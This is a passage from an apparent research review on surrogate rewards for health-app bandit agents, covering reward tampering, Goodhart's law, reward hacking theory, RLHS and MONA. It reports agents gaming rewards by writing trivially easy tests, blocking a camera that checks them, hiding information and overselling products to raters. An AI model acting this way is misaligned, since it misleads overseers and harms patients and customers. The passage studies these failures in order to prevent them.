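For instance, a parent who has just read a kind message might give a more cheerful answer out of politeness. With the starting weights in ADAPTS-HCT, an answer 0.6 lower adds 0.6 to the reward and sending the message subtracts 0.5, so the agent gains 0.1 although the parent feels no better. The same could happen with automatic measurements. A HeartSteps suggestion that reminds someone to put on their activity tracker will increase their recorded steps even if they walk no further than usual.

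Designers can look for such problems with a causal influence diagram, a causal graph that also marks the agent's decision, what the agent observes and what it gets rewarded for. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to find the variables that an agent gains by influencing. They define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X as a case in which, under every optimal policy, some decision d satisfies

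$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{observations}]$$

Here U is the total reward under the agent's chosen action. U_{X_d} is what the reward would be if X took the value that decision d would give it, while the agent's decision affected everything else as before. If the averages of U and U_{X_d} differ, the agent's influence on X affects its average reward.

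Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to the reward. For the care-partner agent, designers can compare the paths to the doses with the paths to the surrogate reward:

| Variable that a message might change | On a path to the doses? | On a path to that day's surrogate reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's actual distress | Yes | Yes |
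| Parent's answer about distress | No | Yes |
| Whether the parent remembers the pills | Yes | No |

The agent may earn more reward without helping anyone by changing a variable that affects the surrogate reward but not the doses. The surrogate also leaves out any effect on doses that comes through variables it doesn't depend on. In practice the app counts recorded doses, not actual doses as the table assumes, so even an agent trained on doses could earn more reward from a message that changed only the record.

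In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the inputs to a reward function from tampering with the function itself. Changing the parent's answer is a simple version of input tampering. If messages are followed by lower distress scores, the agent can learn to do this by trial and error, without a plan or any understanding of the questionnaire.

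*Agent Incentives* also shows that a missing path can be useful. In its main example, a recommender system earns reward for clicks, and one path runs from the posts it shows through the user's opinions to the clicks. The system may therefore gain by making people's opinions more extreme, if this makes their clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with their original opinions. This surrogate reward deliberately leaves out the path through opinions, so changing them earns nothing. The prediction has to exclude the effect of earlier posts, for example by using a model trained on posts shown one at a time.

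The method shows which incentives are possible but not how strong they are, and it cannot reveal an arrow missing from the graph. It is probably most useful for measurements, because designers choose the questions and sensors themselves and know how these feed into the reward.

### What adding the action to the fit repairs

Designers can also correct for a wrong graph by giving the action its own weight in the regression. In the simple regression described earlier, the direct and indirect effects then add up to the plain difference in average outcomes. If the app assigns messages at random and the regression predicts the true outcome, the total is therefore right on average, whether the original error was a direct path, a common cause or a changed measurement.

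In the example of the polite parent, the regression predicts the relationship rating. Messages lower the parent's reported distress by 0.6 without changing the rating, so if the weight on distress is −1, the weight on the message will settle at −0.6 and cancel the false gain. The designers' prior weight of −0.5 on the message would cancel most of that gain from the first day. The HeartSteps formula gives the suggestion no weight, so it lacks this protection.

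The repair captures only effects on the outcome that the regression predicts. The care-partner agent's regression predicts relationship quality, so it can't detect a message that makes the parent forget the pills. The relationship agent's regression predicts doses and includes the game, so it can detect a direct effect in the same week, but it will miss an effect on the following week that bypasses both the relationship rating and burden. A single weight on the action also won't show which families a message harms.

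The price is that the noise comes back. The table gives the chance that the fitted reward points to the better action in the earlier example, where the mediated effect is 0.06:

| Decisions so far | No direct effect: action left out | No direct effect: action included | Direct harm of 0.10: action left out | Direct harm of 0.10: action included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 96% | 70% | 4% | 64% |
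| 2,450 | over 99% | 92% | under 1% | 83% |
| 24,500 | over 99% | over 99% | under 1% | over 99% |

Leaving the action out gives the correct answer much sooner if the graph is right, but if the graph misses the action's direct harm, more data make the agent more certain of the wrong answer.

Several algorithms are designed to avoid this choice. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (2025) uses surrogates only to reduce noise in the estimate of the real reward, so the surrogates can have any amount of bias and can even rank the actions wrongly. In the long run, the algorithm's losses are proportional to 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the surrogate and the real reward. With a mediator that explains 8% of the variance, as in the example, the losses would fall by about 8%.

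Lee and Kosorok also keep the real outcome as the objective, but measure it less often. Their method measures more often when the policies still in contention would choose different actions, because an outcome can't help to rank policies that all make the same choice. Apart from logarithmic factors, their limit on total losses is proportional to 1 + √(T/B), where T is the number of decisions and B is the number of outcomes measured. Measuring a quarter of the outcomes instead of all of them raises this expression from 2 to 3, so the limit rises by only half. This would help a team whose outcomes are expensive to measure, but the care-partner agent's problem is noise, which it would have even if the app measured the outcome of every dose.

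An algorithm can also rely on the mediator until the data suggest that it doesn't carry the whole effect. Bilodeau, Wang and Roy (2022), in *Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits*, found that an algorithm that assumes the mediator carries the whole effect can do orders of magnitude worse than a standard bandit algorithm when that assumption is false. Their algorithm does not require knowing in advance whether the assumption is true. It achieves the best possible guarantee if the assumption is true, and loses much less than earlier causal algorithms if it is false. Some loss is unavoidable, because an algorithm with the best worst-case guarantee cannot also take full advantage of every mediator that carries the whole effect.

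### When the bias is worth accepting

Defenders of surrogate rewards reply that noise is a bigger problem than bias in a short trial. *Mediator-Based Reward Design in Online Contextual Bandit* supports this when the run is short relative to the error. How short it must be depends partly on how likely the designers think a harmful path is.

Suppose they believe that a message either has no direct effect or does direct harm of 0.10, and they will pick one action after a set number of decisions and keep to it. After 350 decisions, leaving the action out of the fit gives the lower expected loss unless they put the chance of direct harm above about 39%. After 2,450 decisions that threshold falls to about 12%, and after 24,500 almost any suspicion of direct harm justifies including the action.

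The first two counts are those for the relationship agent and the care-partner agent in the ADAPTS-HCT pilot. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for the game. It is weaker for messages to the care partner, because a one-in-eight chance of missing a harm is not remote when many parents manage the pills themselves. Real effects may well be smaller than the invented ones, which would raise both thresholds.

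Xu and colleagues also defend leaving out the other paths because they are probably too faint to detect. That is a good reason not to ask the agent to learn those paths during the pilot, but it doesn't show that they are unimportant, because the main path is hard to detect too. In the example, a direct harm of 0.10 is large enough to turn a helpful message into a harmful one, but an analyst would need about 3,200 decisions to detect it, more than the care-partner agent will make. The defence works only if the missing paths are weak compared with the path in the graph, not just compared with the noise.

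The simulations of ADAPTS-HCT include a test that removes the arrows from the mediators to the doses. A more informative test would add a direct arrow from the care partner's message to missed doses and strengthen it until the surrogate reward does worse than learning from the doses themselves. Clinicians could then judge whether a direct effect that large is plausible.

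## Does a fitted model survive being optimised?

A causal graph with no missing arrows can still produce a poor surrogate reward, because designers fit the weights to past behaviour and the agent then behaves differently. Suppose an app sends messages on a share d of the days in a week, and the true benefit, in standard deviations of the outcome, is 0.4d − 0.4d². Messages help at first but wear people out as they become more frequent. In the app's records, d is spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. The designers fit a straight line to these records and get a slope of 0.24.

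| Message rate (d) | Benefit predicted by the line | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.059 | 0.064 |
| 0.4 | 0.107 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 0.131 | 0.100 |
| 0.8 | 0.203 | 0.064 |
| 1.0 | 0.251 | 0 |

Within the records, the line is never wrong by more than 0.011, and it accounts for 97% of the variation in the benefit. An agent that maximises the prediction will send a message every day. The predicted benefit of this is 0.25, but the true benefit is zero. The best rate is 0.5 messages a day, just outside the range the records cover.

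The designers could hardly have detected the bend from the old data. If the weekly outcome also has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the same sample-size formula as before shows that an analyst would need about 10,000 weeks of records to detect the slope and about 345,000 to detect the bend. If the rates had ranged from 0 to 1, about 8,800 weeks would have been enough to detect the bend.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

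Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. Each corresponds to a fault in a fitted reward:

| Variant | Fault in the fitted reward | Example in a messaging app |
|---|---|---|
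| Regressional | The highest prediction is partly luck | The message that looks best is one whose estimate is too high |
| Extremal | The agent leaves the range in which the model was accurate | The app sends messages daily on evidence from rates up to 0.4 |
| Causal | The measure predicts the outcome but changing it doesn't help | The app calms a parent, but side effects caused both the distress and the missed doses |
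| Adversarial | People respond to how the system uses the measure | A patient exaggerates their burden to get fewer messages |

The regressional version affects every noisy estimate. Suppose the true effects of ten kinds of message vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and estimation error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.34, but the true effect of that message will average only about 0.07. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest version to deal with, using Bayesian statistics. A prior that matches the spread of the true effects would shrink the estimate from 0.34 to 0.07. The agent would still choose the same message, which is the right choice on the evidence, but the designers would no longer overestimate its effect.

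Shrinking by a fixed proportion depends on the errors being roughly normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, a higher score goes with a worse outcome among the highest scores. A faulty step counter that occasionally records 50,000 steps could have this effect. The HeartSteps team uses the logarithm of the step count, which greatly reduces the influence of such readings.

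Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal version into two types. In the first, the model is too simple, like the straight line in the example. In the second, the relationship changes beyond some point. For instance, people might turn off notifications once they get more than two a day. Records of people who got one a day would not show this, so even a very flexible model fitted to those records would miss it.

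The causal version can arise even when the model predicts well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model, a network trained to predict how highly people will rate a language model's answers. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. If the reward model learns to reward length, the language model will write longer answers without making them more informative.

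### A small average error and a large loss

A fitted reward's average error on past data, which designers usually check, is a poor guide to the agent's eventual loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that an optimised policy concentrates on cases where the model greatly overestimates the reward, so a model that is accurate on average can still lead to large losses.

For example, suppose an app can send 100 different messages. The model correctly predicts an effect of 0.05 for 99 of them. The other one is patronising and has a true effect of −0.50, but the model predicts 0.10. If each message makes up 1% of the records, the average error is only 0.006. An agent that maximises the prediction will always send the patronising message, and each time it will do 0.55 worse than if it had sent any other. If that message made up one record in 10,000, the average error would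 be a hundred times smaller, but the agent would still lose 0.55 each time.

Developers of language models limit this by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. As *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the best policy under the usual penalty is a reweighted version of the original policy:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(a)/\beta\big)$$

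Here π₀ is the original policy, r̂ is the fitted reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.05, the agent sends the patronising message 2.7% of the time instead of 1%, and with β = 0.01 this rises to 60%. The same fitted reward, with the same average error, can therefore be nearly harmless or quite damaging depending on how hard the agent optimises it.

The accuracy that matters is accuracy on the agent's own behaviour. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that reward models with high accuracy on other models' outputs, but low accuracy on those of the model in training, were poor at training it and tended to cause reward hacking. In reward hacking, the agent earns a high surrogate reward while doing badly on the true objective. The same experiments offer some support for surrogate rewards, since less accurate reward models with more varied scores improved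 the true reward faster than a perfectly accurate one that gave nearly the same score to everything the language model wrote.

### When a surrogate reward cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

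where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, an agent can never lower one return by raising the other.

Their main example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. Suppose the surrogate reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either always cleans a room or never does, the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. If it can also act at random, they sometimes do, which makes the pair of rewards hackable. For example, cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen, every time, scores 0 on the surrogate and 1 on the true reward.

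Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the agent can choose any probability for each action, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because an expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If all these frequencies can vary and two such sums never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, their weights must be the same up to scale, apart from differences that never affect the ranking.

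The theorem also covers agents whose action probabilities are restricted to a range. The Oralytics agent sends prompts with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, but it can adjust every probability slightly up or down within that range, which is all the proof requires. The theorem would not apply if the designer limited the agent to a short list of fixed schedules, because every finite list has some surrogate that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward and cannot be hacked. But finding that surrogate would require knowing a good deal about the true reward.

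In practice, the definition is too strict to separate good surrogates from bad ones. A surrogate that weighted burden at −0.21 instead of the correct −0.20 would generally count as hackable, although an agent trained on it would behave almost perfectly. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Because the theorem rules out a complete guarantee against hacking, designers need to know how much true reward an agent can lose and how far it can safely optimise the surrogate.

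### Stopping before the true reward falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a surrogate eventually reduces the true reward. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, and drew a random true reward for each. They made surrogates by blending increasing amounts of a second random reward into the true one. In 19.3% of cases, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the surrogate harder. Experts don't choose rewards at random, so this figure doesn't estimate how often a designed surrogate will fail, but it shows that the pattern doesn't require an unusual environment.

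They explain this geometrically, representing each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies of each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward is a direction in that space. An agent that starts inside the shape moves in the surrogate's direction, which also improves the true reward if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the agent reaches a side, it can only move along that side, which may reduce the true reward.

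Designers who know that the angle is at most θ can stop the agent in time. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the true reward cannot fall as long as the agent stops at the first step where

$$\frac{J_{\text{surrogate}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{surrogate}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin\theta \cdot \lVert R_{\text{surrogate}} \rVert$$

Here η is the policy's point in the space, and the last term is the fastest rate at which the surrogate return could rise if the space had no sides. When θ is 30 degrees, the agent stops once a change in behaviour raises the surrogate return at less than half that rate.

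The rule prevented every fall in the experiments but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops the agent as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even if most would still be rising. It also requires an upper bound on θ, and if the designers set it too low, the guarantee fails. A team with two fitted weights and no long-term data has little basis for choosing the bound.

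### Staying close to past behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a surrogate r-correlated if it has a correlation of r with the true reward across the states and actions of a reference policy, such as the way an app sent messages in an earlier trial. They define reward hacking as occurring when an agent trained on the surrogate earns less true reward than the reference policy did. Maximising the straight line meets this definition. The line has a correlation of 0.985 with the true benefit in the past records, but an agent that maximises it gets zero benefit, compared with an average of 0.059 in those records.

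They prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R) - J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

R is the true reward, R̃ is the surrogate, π₀ is the reference policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under π₀. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from π₀. It is the ratio of each state-action pair's frequency under the new policy to its frequency under π₀, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

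Suppose the app now varies its rate evenly between 0.3 and 0.4. These rates are four times as common as before, so χ² is 3. The formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.029 over the past average, and the actual gain is 0.032. If the app instead sends messages every day, χ² is infinite because the records contain no such weeks, so the formula guarantees nothing. Training an agent to maximise the surrogate minus a penalty proportional to √χ² therefore encourages it to improve while staying close to behaviour that is common in the records.

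Laidlaw and colleagues tested such penalties in five settings, including a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes. In the simulator, the true reward reflects the patient's health, and the surrogate overemphasises the cost of insulin.

| How the agent learned to give insulin | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Surrogate without a penalty | −599.0 |
| Surrogate, with a χ² penalty on changes in action probabilities | −74.8 |
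| Surrogate, with a χ² penalty on changes in how often states and actions occur | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

The best penalty recovered most of the benefit of training on the true reward. However, these results use the penalty strength that worked best for each method, and designers can identify that strength only by measuring the true reward.

The penalty on action probabilities failed because small changes in each decision can add up. If an app makes 14 decisions a week and sends a message with probability 0.5 each time, a user gets at least 12 messages in fewer than 1% of weeks. At a probability of 0.8, the figure is about 45%, so a limit of 0.8 on each decision does not keep the weekly dose close to its past level. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent in a contextual bandit problem, where actions do not affect later states. Designers of health apps can't rely on this equivalence,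 because an agent's actions affect later states even if the agent ignores those effects.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead train an agent to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the surrogate. This gives a tighter limit, which raises the guaranteed gain in the example from 0.029 to 0.031. Their agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with the original penalty. One version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and reports the weights that would do the most damage, which a clinician could inspect. This version's advantage shrank when the true reward depended on a feature that was not included, so it offers limited help when the causal graph is missing an arrow. Designers must also choose the correlation r, and the researchers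 know of no principled way to choose it.

Designers can also correct the surrogate. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to revise the reward and proves, under its assumptions, that a policy optimal for the revised reward does at least as well as the reference policy.

### Language models rewarded for later consequences

Developers of language models have the same problem when a rater has to judge advice before its consequences are known. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a shopping assistant that knows each product's features, while the customer has to ask about them. If the customer rates the conversation before using the product, the assistant can get a high rating by making the product sound better than it is. The rating is a prediction of the customer's satisfaction, and the assistant can influence that prediction without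 improving the outcome.

Liang and colleagues' method, hindsight simulation, uses a model to simulate what happens after the customer's decision and shows the rater the result before they give a rating. For example, the rater learns whether the television the customer bought has the 8K resolution they wanted. The simulator does not see the conversation, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to make the simulated outcome better than the facts.

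They trained two versions of a small language model, Llama-3-8B, using a larger model in place of human raters. They then ran a study with 200 people and ten shopping tasks. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. A customer who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
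|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a designer who monitored only those would have had no reason to prefer the second. Yet customers of the first did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. But this task suits the method because the outcome follows directly from a table of product features. To simulate how a message to a parent affects doses two weeks later, designers would need a fitted model of the family, which could have any of the errors that a surrogate reward can have.

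*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different failure, in which an agent uses an early step to make a later reward easier to earn. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then earned reward for writing code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests.

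Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains each step only on its own reward, which is the sum of two parts:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

MONA rewards each action using the immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The model no longer gains from writing easy tests, because success in the second step does not add to the reward for the first. In the programming experiment, training with MONA produced less measured reward than ordinary training, but the resulting code did better on the separate tests. In a second setting, MONA stopped a model from passing itself forbidden information in a hidden form.

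A third test used a grid in which an agent got 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then score with both. An agent that looked only one step ahead, with guidance from an overseer, pushed in a single box as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the overseer's guidance, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to finish the task, but for a range of horizons it still finished without blocking the camera.

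Oralytics has almost the same structure as MONA, in that its agent ignores future rewards, brushing quality is the immediate reward, and experts use a penalty to express their view of the later consequences. The ADAPTS-HCT relationship agent also ignores rewards beyond its own, but its reward includes a prediction based on what happened after the action. Farquhar and colleagues warn against this. When they based the approval on the results of running another, fixed model from that point, reward hacking came back because the agent learned to influence the fixed model.

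The two methods therefore conflict, because hindsight simulation uses later outcomes to judge an action and MONA excludes them. Farquhar and colleagues were thinking mainly of future systems whose plans people can't follow, and wrote in early 2025 that systems at the time did not need MONA. An agent with a dozen weights and two actions has little capacity for such plans. A mistaken forecast is much more likely to cause harm in a health app, so its designers should generally want more outcome data in the reward.

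### How far a small agent can push

Most of this evidence comes from agents that can take many actions. The small linear agents in ADAPTS-HCT can only send a message or offer a game, so they cannot write a manipulative message or block a sensor. They also have little data, so they keep trying both actions for much of the pilot and may never follow the surrogate closely enough to reach its worst errors. Short-sighted agents were also less affected by this kind of failure in the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, and the relationship agent and the Oralytics agent are both as short-sighted as possible.

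Even so, an agent with two actions can produce the failure in the messaging example by always sending. Limiting its probability of sending helps. If it can't send on more than 80% of days, the benefit is 0.064 instead of zero, which is slightly better than the past average but about a third less than the best rate would give. The limit also works only if the designers set it below the level at which messages become harmful, and they can't find that level from the fitted line.

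The protection that comes from having little data disappears as an app grows. If the true relationship isn't linear, an agent that confidently follows a linear model can do more harm per family than the pilot did.

### What refitting corrects

Designers can refit the model as the agent's behaviour changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this by reweighting the original data. If the current policy takes an action twice as often as the old one did, the method counts each old example of that action twice. Refitting the reward model after every few updates clearly improved language models on summarisation and chat tasks. The method requires the probability of each past action, which an app can record if it randomises its messages.

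Reweighting can't supply data that was never collected. In the messaging example, giving more weight to the highest recorded rates would lower the fitted slope from 0.24 towards 0.08, the true slope at a rate of 0.4. The fitted slope would still be positive, so the agent would still send a message every day.

New data would correct the slope, but a straight line can't represent a best rate in the middle. Ignoring noise, suppose the app sends messages every day and refits the line to all the data so far. Once the new weeks make up about 7% of the data, the slope turns negative and the agent stops sending. After a few weeks without messages, the slope is positive again and the agent goes back to sending every day. It keeps switching between two policies that are both worth nothing. With a limit of 80%, the agent stays at 80% because the new weeks are slightly better than the average old week,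 so the slope never turns negative.

A squared term in the formula would solve both problems, provided the app had tried enough different rates. Small steps would also work in principle. The app could vary its rate slightly around the current level, fit a line to recent weeks only, and move in the direction of the slope until the rate settled near 0.5. But at a rate of 0.4, varying by 0.1 either way, the app would need about 370,000 weeks of data to distinguish the slope from zero.

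For other faults, the value of refitting depends on the cause:

- **Lucky estimates:** refitting corrects an overrated message quickly, because the agent keeps sending it. An underrated message can stay underrated unless the app continues to try it, so a minimum probability such as the 0.2 in Oralytics is useful.
- **Common causes:** refitting doesn't remove the bias.
- **People who adapt:** refitting can follow a change in how patients answer questions, but only after the agent has acted on the old pattern for a while, and patients may then change again.
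- **The wrong target:** refitting a model of relationship quality still reveals nothing about direct effects on doses.

The ADAPTS-HCT pilot will provide only 350 family-weeks of data, far fewer than the 8,800 needed to find the bend in the example even if the rates covered the full range. A pilot of this size therefore has to rely mainly on its limits and its experts to keep the agent from making harmful choices. A platform with 10,000 users could collect enough data in a week by randomly assigning them different message rates, but some users would receive too many messages.

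## Can a bad surrogate reward be caught in time?

If a pilot is too small for its data to correct the reward, its designers have to rely on checks they make beforehand. Most teams begin with a simulator, a program that generates artificial patients for the agent to learn on. A simulated trial is quick and can't harm anyone, but it can expose an error in the causal graph only if the artificial patients behave in ways the graph rules out.

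### A simulator built from the experts' beliefs

The ADAPTS-HCT simulator uses data from Roadmap 2.0, an earlier study of transplant patients and their care partners. That study did not record doses or relationship quality, and it did not randomise daily messages. Xu and colleagues therefore used other measurements in their place:

| What the trial will measure | What the simulator uses |
|---|---|
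| Whether the patient took the dose | Whether the patient's step count over 12 hours was above a threshold |
| The care partner's distress | How long the care partner slept |
| Relationship quality that week | Whether both people reported a good mood over the week |

They cite evidence that step counts and adherence are correlated. But a bout of side effects could lower a patient's mood and step count in the same week, which would make a good relationship look more useful than it is.

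The team could not estimate the effect of a message or a game from the data, so they set those effects by hand. For example, they set the basic effect of a message to the patient at 20% to 50% of the fitted model's weight on the previous dose.

They also forced some of the fitted weights to agree with the experts. If a family's data suggested that a good relationship went with fewer doses, they set that weight to zero, so a better relationship cannot reduce doses in any simulated family. The rule can also create a benefit out of noise. If relationship quality made no difference in any family, and the estimates varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, replacing the negative estimates with zero would leave an average effect of +0.04.

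The simulations are still a reasonable test of whether surrogate rewards speed up learning when the experts are right. They can't test whether the experts are right, because the experts' beliefs are built into the simulated families.

Xu and colleagues describe two versions of the simulator that violate the causal graph, but the paper gives no results for either. The first adds a direct effect of the care partner's distress on doses. This may be a mild test, because the standard formula for doses already includes distress, and the team allowed distress only to reduce doses. Calming the care partner then helps by both routes, so the surrogate reward would still favour the right action. The second version is a much harder test, because it draws the effects of the mediators at random and some have the wrong sign. Its results would be worth publishing. The paper links to the team's code, so other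 researchers may be able to run this test.

### A simulator fitted to a randomised trial

Liu and colleagues had better data for ADAPT, the activity trial. They fitted their simulator to an earlier trial that randomised the same kind of suggestion, so they could estimate the effects instead of choosing them. They adjusted the effects by hand only to create the weaker and stronger settings.

To check the simulator, they generated 100 artificial histories for each of the 28 participants and counted how many real measurements fell within the middle 95% of the simulated ones. The share was 92.7% for the weekly score, 93.8% for expected enjoyment, 89.9% for step counts, and 97.7% for measures of engagement with the app. These are good results, but the team checked the simulator on the same people whose data they used to build it.

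However, good coverage is weak evidence that a simulator gets the effects of suggestions right, because those effects are small compared with ordinary variation. Suppose a suggestion lowers a score by 0.1 standard deviations in reality but raises it by 0.1 in the simulator. About 94.5% of the real scores after a suggestion would still fall within the simulator's 95% interval. An agent trained in this simulator would learn to send harmful suggestions.

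Testing a new policy also requires the simulator to extrapolate beyond its data. The earlier trial's active phase lasted 12 weeks, while ADAPT will run for 36, so nobody has observed how participants respond to suggestions after week 12. The simulator and the reward share a causal graph, so an arrow missing from one is probably missing from the other.

In *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend that simulators for apps like these include data from disengaged participants where possible, because a real deployment will include such people. The ADAPT team left out eight participants who had too little data. Some of them may have been the people who tired of the app most, in which case the simulator understates burden.

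### Trying other graphs

Designers can test how much a reward depends on the graph by building simulators from several graphs. Gazi and colleagues advise using expert knowledge to create simulator variants that cover gaps in the earlier data. Liu and colleagues say that ADAPT needs such sensitivity analyses.

The ADAPTS-HCT graph links nine of the 28 possible pairs of variables. Linking one more pair gives at least 19 alternative graphs, and linking two more gives at least 171. Experts could discard the impossible ones. For each of the rest, the team could find out before the trial how strong the new links must be to make the surrogate reward a bad choice.

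Before any outcomes arrive, this would show which missing arrows would do the most damage, but not which of them exist. It will also miss any variable that nobody thought to include, such as side effects, which are not among the graph's eight kinds of variable.

### Testing single arrows

A micro-randomised trial provides direct evidence about some of the arrows in the causal graph. At each decision, the app randomly chooses whether to send a message, so one person may be randomised hundreds of times. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) explains that these messages target short-term outcomes that designers believe mediate the effect on the long-term outcome.

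Such a trial tests the arrow from message to mediator fairly quickly. In an invented example where a message lowers distress by 0.3 standard deviations, an analyst needs about 350 decisions to detect the effect, which 25 families provide in two weeks. Designers would also learn if a message had no effect on distress or increased it. The arrow from the mediator to the outcome is harder to test because the app can't randomise distress.

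Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, provides a way to skip the mediator and estimate a message's effect on the final outcome. The distal causal excursion effect of decision t is

$$\tau(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(\text{send at } t) - Y(\text{do not send at } t)\,\big]$$

where Y is the outcome at the end of the trial and the app makes every other decision by its usual random rule. If the app can't safely send at t, for example because the person is driving, both options mean sending nothing.

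In its simplest form, the estimate weights each final outcome by one over the probability of the action the app took, then compares outcomes with and without a message. If the app sends a message 60% of the time, outcomes after a message are weighted by 1/0.6 and the rest by 1/0.4. Qian also subtracts a predicted outcome to reduce noise. The estimate stays valid in large samples even if the prediction is poor, because the designers know the true probabilities.

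The excursion effect includes every route from the message to the outcome, even those the experts didn't draw. Designers can therefore compare it with the effect their surrogate reward predicts. A clear difference would mean the reward is wrong.

The effect also depends on how often the trial sends messages. Suppose each message adds 100 steps to the final outcome, but every two messages in a row subtract 80. If the app sends with probability p, the effect of one more message is 100 − 160p for decisions in the middle of the trial:

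| Probability of sending | Effect of one more message |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | +52 steps |
| 0.6 | +4 steps |
| 0.8 | −28 steps |

An effect close to zero at a sending probability of 0.6 means that 0.6 is close to the best fixed probability, which is 0.625 here, not that messages are useless. An agent that sends messages more often than the trial did could do harm even if the trial found a benefit.

Qian applied the method to the first HeartSteps trial, in which 37 people each had 210 decisions over six weeks. The outcome was the average daily step count in the last week:

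| Estimate | Steps a day in week 6 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a suggestion in weeks 1 to 5 | +69 | −107 to 245 |
| Effect at the first decision | +344 | −74 to 761 |
| Change in the effect with each later decision | −3.4 | −7.5 to 0.7 |

Qian concludes that early suggestions may matter more for building a habit, even though they come furthest before the outcome. If so, a reward that counts the next half hour's steps equally throughout the study would undervalue early suggestions. But every interval includes zero, so this is only a hypothesis.

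Even the average of 69 steps is implausibly large for a single suggestion. If the app sent suggestions at 60% of the 175 decisions in those five weeks and their effects added up, people would be walking about 7,200 more steps every day. An effect of 5 steps per suggestion, or about 525 a day in total, is easier to believe. At this trial's precision, detecting it would take more than 90,000 people.

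### The Thumbtack protocol

Companies can compare many messages on far more users. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, describe a set of checks from the online marketplace Thumbtack, where an agent chooses which notification to send and the true outcome, such as a purchase, takes weeks to arrive. The checks use a log of past messages that the company assigned at random:

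1. Calculate each message's average proxy score and average true outcome. If the messages with the highest proxy scores have the worst outcomes, reject the proxy.
2. Compare three policies: always sending the best single message, learning one best message for everyone, and choosing a message for each user. If the simpler policies do as well, don't personalise.
3. Replay the log one message at a time to see how quickly an agent learns from the proxy.
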